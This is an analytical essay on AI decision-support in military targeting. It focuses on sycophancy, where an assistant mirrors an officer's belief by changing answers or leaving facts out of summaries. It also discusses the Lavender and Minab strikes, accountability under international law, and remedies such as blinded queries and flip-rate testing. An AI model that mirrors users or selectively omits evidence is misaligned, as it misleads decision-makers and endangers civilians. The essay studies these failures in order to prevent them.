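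The operator, who types the question, is often an analyst rather than the commander who approves the strike. Analysts can ask neutral questions, and when they do not, they can record that so the commander can give the AI's reply less weight.

The commander's duties under Article 57 extend beyond approving attacks. The committee on the Belgrade bombing also said that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. A commander who lets the staff rely on an untested assistant has arguably failed in that duty before anyone proposes a target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend naming one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. This would prevent people from shifting responsibility to one another, but if the named person has no way to detect mirroring, the rule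 would mainly determine who is blamed.

The people who procure the system should bear most of the responsibility, because they can measure its flip rate and refuse to buy it. Article 36 of the protocol already requires states to review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Lawyers disagree about whether this covers advisory software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would remove the doubt by making legal reviews of decision-support systems mandatory.

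Developers know most about how their models behave in general but may know little about how a military unit uses them. A former senior military official told Defense One that AI companies probably have only one or two people on site helping users, if any. IHL places few direct duties on software companies, but American liability law gives them a reason to disclose known dangers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from some lawsuits over design defects, on conditions that include warning the government of dangers the contractor knew about and the government did not. A company that measured its model's tendency to agree with operators and did not disclose it might lose that protection, although foreign victims would face other obstacles in an American court.

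All of this requires records. Woodcock and Dorsey say that complex systems make it harder to trace what information was available and what people ignored. To show that an assistant had mirrored an officer's view, an investigator would need the exact question, the documents the assistant could read, its answer and the model version. States dropped traceability from the UN text in September, so each ministry must decide for itself whether to keep such records.

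### What makes information usable

An officer can make reasonable use of information only if it arrives in a usable form. The same assessment of the building could arrive in two ways:

| What the officer needs | Hard to use | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "Reporting indicates that the building is clear" | One drone pass, with no report from anyone on the ground |
| Age | "Recent imagery" | An image taken 31 hours ago |
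| Uncertainty | "Assessed as clear" | No people visible, but the camera covered only the front |
| Omitted alternatives | "Military storehouse" | Possibly a storehouse with a flat above it; one report of a family is in the file |
| Time to read | The summary arrives as the aircraft reaches the target | The summary arrives early enough to open two reports |

Language models can remove clues about a source when they rewrite a report. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who has studied how these models make writing more uniform, told Defense One that the process "washes away signals about who the author is". A commander may know that one analyst is cautious and another excitable, but cannot adjust for this if a model has rewritten both reports in the same calm prose.

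Software can make information fresher by delivering it faster. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites an American general who credited AI with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. But faster delivery does not update a record that was already old when it was sent, and its prompt arrival may make it look new.

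Speed also leaves commanders less time to read. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough as AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A commander with 30 seconds to decide has to trust the summary, so whoever or whatever wrote it has in effect chosen the facts behind the decision.

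### Mirroring by omission

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still mirror its reader. Suppose the file on the building contains six reports, and the officer asks for a summary in three sentences. An assistant that mirrors by omission might choose them like this:

| Report in the file | Included if the officer expects "clear" | Included if the officer expects "occupied" |
|---|---|---|
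| Fighters stored rockets in the building last week | Yes | Yes |
| Two drone passes showed no movement | Yes | No |
| The building has used no electricity since March | Yes | No |
| An informant says a family with children has moved in | No | Yes |
| A neighbour saw people carrying mattresses inside | No | Yes |
| The street was quiet on Sunday | No | No |

If true facts were selected in a staff office as they were in the earlier simulations, the first officer would read about an abandoned rocket store and the second about a family living above one.

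An assistant could also include every report and still tilt the summary. It might call the informant's report "unconfirmed" but not the drone passes, although nobody has confirmed either. It might also put the family in the last line of a long page, which an officer in a hurry may not reach. These choices are harder to call errors than a missing report.

An assistant that omits a report from its summary is mirroring the officer's belief if it would have included the report for an officer with the opposite belief. The omission alone doesn't prove mirroring, because every summary leaves something out.

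The flip rate as usually measured could miss all this, because neither summary of the building contains a recommendation that could change. Testers would have to compare which facts appear in each summary. In the example, four of the six reports appear in only one of them. No known study has made this comparison with military summaries.

### Lavender

Much of the public debate about cursory human review comes from Israel's war in Gaza. The Washington Institute lists Lavender among the AI-assisted systems that Israel has used to combine intelligence and recommend targets. The best-known account of Lavender is an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

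According to those officers, Lavender gave people in Gaza a score for how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage it marked as many as 37,000. The army had checked a sample and found the system right about 90% of the time, and early in the war it allowed officers to treat the system's output much like an order. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

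At 20 seconds each, one officer could work through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10% error rate held across the list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. Checking that the target was male could catch errors that involved women, but it could not distinguish a militant from a male police officer or a man with a similar name.

The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and the army's own rules.

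In both accounts, software brings intelligence together and people formally decide. The accounts differ on how the software produced its output and how much work those people did. The army's rule may well have existed on paper while officers under pressure ignored it, but nobody has published logs showing how long reviews took. The 20-second figure therefore rests on detailed but anonymous testimony from people who said they had used the system. That testimony deserves to be taken seriously, but it does not establish how every unit worked.

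Neither account provides evidence of sycophancy. As the officers described it, Lavender was a scoring system, not a chatbot, so a reviewer's opinion was not an input to its scores. The officers complained of nearly the opposite of sycophancy, that people went along with the names the machine proposed.

An officer told Abraham that the number of people marked depended on where staff set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. A commander who expected to find many militants could therefore have obtained a longer list, which resembles the mirroring that thresholds can produce.

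### Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab is better documented, although the official report has not been published. The strike took place on 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American campaign against Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Iranian figures are higher.

#### Responsibility for the strike

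There is strong evidence that American forces hit the school. Munitions experts identified a US Tomahawk missile in a video of a strike nearby, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry found the United States at fault. Israel denies any part in the school strike. President Trump first suggested without evidence that Iran might have fired the missile. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, later testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck.

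#### Stale data and ignored warnings

Satellite images reviewed by the Washington Post show that from 2015 a wall separated the school from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. They also show new entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. The American target list apparently never reflected these changes. Accounts of how the list described the building vary, and one person told the Post it was labeled as a factory.

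Several reports describe how the old record went uncorrected. According to The Decoder's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting, an analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but investigators found that others missed the analyst's note because the military's systems did not communicate with each other. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the target database. He said in a documentary that staff were supposed to revalidate targets every three to five years, that many records went far longer without review, and that senior personnel had received repeated warnings.

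Some of those warnings were in the databases. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. If so, better information on the screen would not have been enough, because commanders had already chosen to disregard the warnings they had.

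Checking would have been feasible. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes a local business listing and dozens of photographs of the pupils online. The United States also chose when the war began, so its planners were not deciding under fire. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that relying on data known to be outdated amounts to reckless disregard rather than a genuine accident.

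The former DIA analyst put the number of potential targets in Iran in the hundreds of thousands, and a US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. This may reduce the blame on the person who signed, but it does not excuse the institution. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon began a programme in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and that the administration ended it in 2025.

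#### AI's part

Accounts conflict on AI's role in the deadly strike on a school in Iran. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026), former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts who had missed changes in the satellite images. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because even an internet search could have revealed the school. A former senior defence official warned the Washington Post against assuming that Maven had picked the school, which was probably on an older list.

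Woodcock and Dorsey think the question of who picked the target is too narrow. In their view, AI helped turn faulty intelligence into strikes faster than people could check it, though it did not necessarily create that intelligence. They cite reports of about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours, or roughly one every 70 seconds. They also relay a claim that Grok generated 2,000 of them, which adds to the conflicting reports about how much the language models in Maven did.

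Speed and scale plausibly contributed, but the evidence for outdated data and limited review is stronger. Planners had decades to build the list and several weeks to recheck it. A slower campaign that relied on the same record could have hit the same building.

Nothing published so far is evidence of sycophancy. The known errors would have reached any user, whatever that person believed. If Maven had displayed the building as a military site, it would have matched the planners' view because both relied on the same old record. The 1999 case was similar, in that the databases all lacked the embassy's address. The analyst's note went missing because systems were not connected, not because a system was mirroring its user's beliefs.

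The military has since changed Maven to deal with this kind of error. Maven can now reassess underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. It still cannot correct the military's master databases. The changes should help with stale records if the warnings do not depend on what the planner expects to find.

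Sycophancy could still have occurred somewhere in the campaign despite the lack of evidence. No public account suggests that investigators have recovered the staff's exchanges with the language model or tested the model for mirroring. The independent investigator submitted a report in April, and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said in October that the Pentagon would withhold it until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it in the month since the vote.

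## Ways to get an independent check

The officer considering the building needed to receive the report about the family, regardless of what he or she already believed. Developers can make that more likely by training the model to agree less with its operator. Staff can withhold the officer's opinion from the model or consult a second source, and the armed force can test the system before anyone relies on it.

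### Making the model less inclined to agree

At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe a way to train for independence almost directly. Applied to the building, it would work like this:

1. The developer gives the model the files and asks who is in the building, without mentioning anyone's opinion. The model reports the family.
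2. The developer adds a line in which the officer says the building is clear.
3. The developer trains the model to respond to this second prompt with its answer from step 1.

The method is practical for military files because nobody needs to know who was really in the building. But if a model misses the family in step 1, the training would only teach it to miss them consistently.

The team tested the method on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Google's Gemma 3 27B avoided that answer 67.8% of the time before training and 79.5% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 86.0% to 89.2%. Neither model's accuracy on ordinary questions changed by much more than a percentage point. Another method, which trained models to prefer their unbiased answer over their sycophantic one, did best on the smallest model but lowered Gemini's rate to 73.0%. A fix that works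 on one model may therefore make its replacement more sycophantic.

Training takes none of the officer's time before a strike. Its main danger is that the model starts to resist valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguished changing an answer because the user merely insists from changing it because the user supplies evidence. They trained four small open models to resist insistence. In one of the worst cases, a Llama model became 32.9 percentage points less likely to abandon correct answers, but also 48.9 to 53.7 points less likely to correct wrong answers when shown evidence. An assistant like that might call the building clear and keep that answer even after the officer pasted in a patrol's report of children inside. Training models both to resist insistence and to respond to evidence reduced the problem but did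 not remove it.

Training on balanced examples may help. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) turned each trivia question into two training prompts, one from a user who was right and one from a user who was wrong, so that a model could not succeed by always disagreeing. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) checked for over-correction by tentatively suggesting the right answer to models that had got a question wrong. Three models trained with its method accepted the suggestion 65% to 80% of the time. Those rates are hard to interpret for an officer's assistant, because the suggestion came without evidence, and accepting unsupported opinions is how mirroring happens. Supplying evidence, as Ma and colleagues did, is a better test.

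*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a constraint on training with human ratings, so that this training cannot make a model more sycophantic than it was before. The model would still keep any mirroring it had already learned from ordinary text, and Wang and colleagues found considerable mirroring of this kind in their experiment.

Developers can also look at what a model assumes about its user. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to score users on traits such as seeking validation, and found the internal activity that went with each score. Turning down the activity for "seeking validation" made models less prone to reassure people about personal problems. But the technique had little effect on factual questions, and turning up "seeking objectivity" made answers vaguer. An officer might still benefit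 from seeing that the assistant had scored a question as a request for reassurance. Developers would need to collect the scores in a separate conversation, because asking for them first sometimes made the reply more sycophantic.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to be sycophantic, but the model can overcorrect. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates over cleaning. Each prompt gave both sides' full accounts, and only the label showing which side was the user's changed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tended to favour the user, but when told not to be sycophantic, it tended to favour the other person. A model that reacts this way does not give an officer an independent check, because its answer still depends on what the officer believes.

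### Keeping the officer's view out

Officers can ask neutral questions. *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), compared 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships and health with versions rewritten as a statement, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."). Two models graded the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy. Replies to the questions scored close to zero. Replies to the other versions scored higher, and the scores rose as the user sounded more certain. A commander who sounds certain may therefore get a more sycophantic answer, even if the commander's rank has no effect.

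Software can do the rewording. In the team's two-step version, one model turns the user's message into a question and passes only that question to a second model. In the one-step version, one model rewrites the message and then answers it. Both reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and the two-step version worked best, perhaps because the answering model never received the original message.

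The questions had no right answers, so the study cannot show that rewording makes answers more accurate. It also tested only single messages, not long conversations. Simple rewording may not be enough, because "The building is clear" becomes "Is the building clear?", which still hints at the answer the officer expects. "Who do these files suggest is in the building?" is more neutral.

A stronger version hides the officer's view from the model. Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with random letters and gave the dispute to a fresh copy of the model, which then had no way to favour the user. The copy must be fresh. In a related experiment on race and gender, they gave models a version of a case without those details and told them to forget the original. The models' answers were further from those of a blinded model than if the researchers had done nothing. Telling an assistant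 to ignore the officer's opinion is therefore a poor substitute for withholding it.

The officer should also see the blinded answer directly. When Christian and Mazor passed blinded answers back to the original model for a final decision, GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of those that favoured the user and 76% of those that did not.

To get an independent check on the building, staff would open a new conversation with the AI and submit the drone reports, the electricity records and the informant's report. They would leave out the commander's guidance and any draft plan that lists the building as clear. The extra query takes a little more computing and time. Separating evidence from opinion in a large file could take much longer, unless staff label documents as they write them.

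This can fail if the evidence collected is already one-sided, because the blinded model sees only the file. Anything else the officer knows should go into the file as a report with a source. The model may also give a report more weight than an opinion. Before any special training, all four models that Ma and colleagues tested corrected themselves less often when a note began "I think" than when the same note appeared as a reference.

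### Adding a second source

A second copy of the model that never sees the officer's opinion can't be swayed by it. If the officer believes a building is clear, and the copy that knows this agrees while the other copy reports a family inside, the difference shows that the first copy was echoing the officer. But copies of one model tend to make the same errors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

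Another company's model may make the same errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, one set of questions had three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

A vote among models doesn't remove errors they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but 15 random guessers would do about as well on a test with four options. Staff can use disagreement between models as a sign that they should look at the files, but not to decide which model to believe.

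Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) worry in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that using the same models will also make commanders think alike, so that fewer people notice what the models miss. Longer explanations from a model do not replace another person's judgement. In an experiment reported in *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a language model's analysis to an AI recommendation did not significantly change people's accuracy or how appropriately they relied on the recommendation.

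A human analyst can provide a more independent check by reading the original reports and writing down an answer before seeing the assistant's answer or the commander's. For six reports on one building, this might take a few minutes. At 340 targets a day, a staff would have to choose which targets its analysts check, such as buildings where people might live and cases where the blinded and ordinary answers differ. The check fails if the analyst asks the same model or knows which answer the commander wants.

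Some organisations assign someone to disagree. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against prevailing assessments. But everyone knows that an assigned dissenter has to object. In an experiment published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who really disagreed prompted more original thinking in a group than people playing devil's advocate.

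A language model told to object to every strike has the same problem in an extreme form. Its objection would carry no information, like the agreement of Goldman's blind follower. Its reasons might still help if they included the informant's report. It would be better to ask the model to list every report suggesting that people are inside, and to let it answer "none". Any report it listed would then be worth checking, because it could have listed nothing.

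### Testing the system

A defence ministry can set a limit on the flip rate, the share of answers that change with the officer's stated view, and reject systems that exceed it. *SyPS* (2026) uses a similar design, putting the same situation to a model with neutral wording, with a plea for validation and with a request not to be sycophantic. For the building, a test could include these versions:

| Officer's stated view | Added material | Answer that passes |
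|---|---|---|
| None | None | Reports the family |
| "I'm convinced it's clear" | None | Reports the family |
| "I'm convinced people live there" | None | Reports the family |
| None | A draft plan listing the building as clear | Reports the family |
| None | After the first answer, a patrol report that the family has left | Changes its answer and cites the patrol |

The version with the patrol report guards against stubbornness, which a low flip rate could otherwise hide.

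Testers need many cases to show that answers rarely change. If they try 50 buildings and no answer changes, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of answers would change. Showing that the rate is below 2% would take about 150 buildings with no changes. Testers should also count changes case by case, because opposite biases can cancel out in an average while still affecting individual cases. GPT-4.1, for example, favoured the user in some of Christian and Mazor's disputes and the other person in others.

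Summaries are harder to test because they have no single right answer. Graders could apply the three conditions for sycophancy that Li and colleagues proposed, but they would not always agree. In a trial with 48 items, three graders' agreement on the final verdict was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

This testing happens before the system is in use, so it doesn't delay a strike. It fails if the test cases are unlike real ones, or if the developer trains the model on the test and the model learns to ignore only the phrases testers use.

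Planted cases test the officer and the assistant together. During an exercise, trainers could tell an officer that a building is clear, put a report of a family inside it in the file, and see whether the officer finds out in time. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then telling the screeners they were fake. Planted cases also keep people in practice at noticing rare dangers. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

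Planted cases take staff time, and people may learn to recognise them. They would also be dangerous in a live target list, because a fictional target could end up in real orders. No known study has tested planted cases with military language models.

### Proposals for combining remedies

Kwik doubts that design alone is enough, so in the published abstract of his Asser Institute study he combines technical changes with user training, and adds tools and procedures to limit the effect on officers' decisions when sycophancy occurs anyway. According to the Asser Institute's summary, developers could train models on conversations in which someone challenges a mistaken assumption, and penalise inaccurate answers that conform to the user's view. Officers could also learn about the risk and avoid wording that triggers agreement.

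It makes sense to use several layers, because each covers a weakness in another. Penalising inaccurate agreement requires a trainer who knows the truth, which is often impossible for questions about an enemy's plans. Neutral wording works without that knowledge, but a tired officer may forget to use it. A procedure that automatically sends a blinded query would still work if the officer forgot. However, the best evidence for each layer comes from civilian tests.

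Rosen and Anderson-Samways make four recommendations to the Pentagon in a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank:

1. **Accountability.** The Pentagon should extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. As well as naming an accountable person and requiring legal reviews, it should have operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage and keep readable records of the model's reasoning.
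2. **Research.** It should pay for more testing, better protection against tampering, and stress tests on simulated "military ranges" that include time pressure.
3. **Acquisition standards.** Systems should resist manipulation, follow commanders' intent reliably and produce faithful records of their reasoning. Suppliers may also have to declare any limits on how well people can interpret their systems.
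4. **Training.** Operators, commanders and technical staff should learn how these systems fail, including through sycophancy.

The simulated ranges would be a good place for planted cases. The standard on intent needs care, because an assistant that mirrors the officer would score very well if testers measured faithfulness to intent by whether the officer got the expected answer.

Annett and Giordano, who work at the National Defense University but write in their own names, propose a model called SYNTHComm, for "Synthesized Command and Control". It requires transparent outputs, decision logs that others can audit, and human checkpoints when an operation reaches set levels of escalation. Commanders would adjust a system's autonomy to the mission, involving people more when the risk is higher. When a system gives advice, people should question its assumptions and logic.

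After a strike, the logs would help an investigator find mirroring. A checkpoint gives the officer time to think but doesn't supply the missing report, and the officer may use the pause to ask the same assistant again. The checkpoint would be more useful if it required an answer from a person or system that had not seen the officer's view. Linking safeguards to autonomy could also miss the problem, because even an assistant with no autonomy can mirror its operator.

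### Distrust and rare warnings

Training officers to distrust the machine should reduce automation bias, but it doesn't teach them to recognize when the machine is right, so it could also make them ignore correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls these errors over-reliance and under-reliance, and defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

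In the earlier calculation, an assistant that mirrored the officer 80% of the time gave 62 warnings per 1,000 targets, and 48 of them were correct. If training led officers to dismiss half of all warnings, they would dismiss about 24 correct ones. But they would also go ahead with about seven lawful strikes that false warnings would have stopped.

Armed forces could reduce this conflict by teaching officers to be especially distrustful when the assistant agrees with them and to open the files at once when it objects. But if overcorrecting for agreeableness has made the assistant too quick to object, its warnings also deserve less attention.

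The advice would also have to change with the system. If new training cut mirroring from 80% to 10%, the correct belief after a "lawful" answer would rise from 0.73 to 0.88, and an officer still following the old advice would give that answer too little weight. Officers therefore need current test results for the assistant they use. No known experiment has examined whether they would follow such advice under pressure.

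Another option is to make people think before they accept an answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which prompting people to deliberate reduced their over-reliance, although they rated the prompts less favourably. It also cites evidence that explanations can make people accept wrong recommendations as well as right ones. Before giving its answer, an assistant could ask the officer what would show that the building was occupied. Some officers would find this irritating, so a ministry should not judge it by user ratings alone.

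### Settled intent

A commander could object that an adviser that keeps arguing against a settled decision slows operations. Staff officers are expected to give their advice and then carry out the order, and an enemy may use any delay to escape. Nichols wants AI agents to work within a commander's intent even when they cannot reach the commander, which would be difficult if they reopened the decision at every step.

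This is a good reason not to let an assistant argue about intent, but it doesn't apply to checking facts. Once the commander has decided that destroying the rocket store is worth the risk, the assistant can draft the order without questioning that judgement. The plan would list the facts it depends on, such as "nobody inside the building as of 14:00". While staff prepare the order, a blinded query could check each fact against new reports and alert the commander only if it found a contradiction.

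Most strikes would then lose no time, and the delays would come in cases where there was something to check. Some alerts would be false. In the earlier calculation, about 23% of warnings were false even when the system was honest, so a commander under fire might reasonably decide not to wait.

The separation requires care with ambiguous words such as "clear". The assistant should report who may be inside and how strong the evidence is, and let the commander decide what risk is acceptable.

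Nichols argues that commanders should qualify agents on real mission tasks, because general scores hide uneven abilities. He cites Claude Mythos Preview, which solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a task that takes ten seconds. One qualifying task could be reporting an unwelcome fact to a confident commander.
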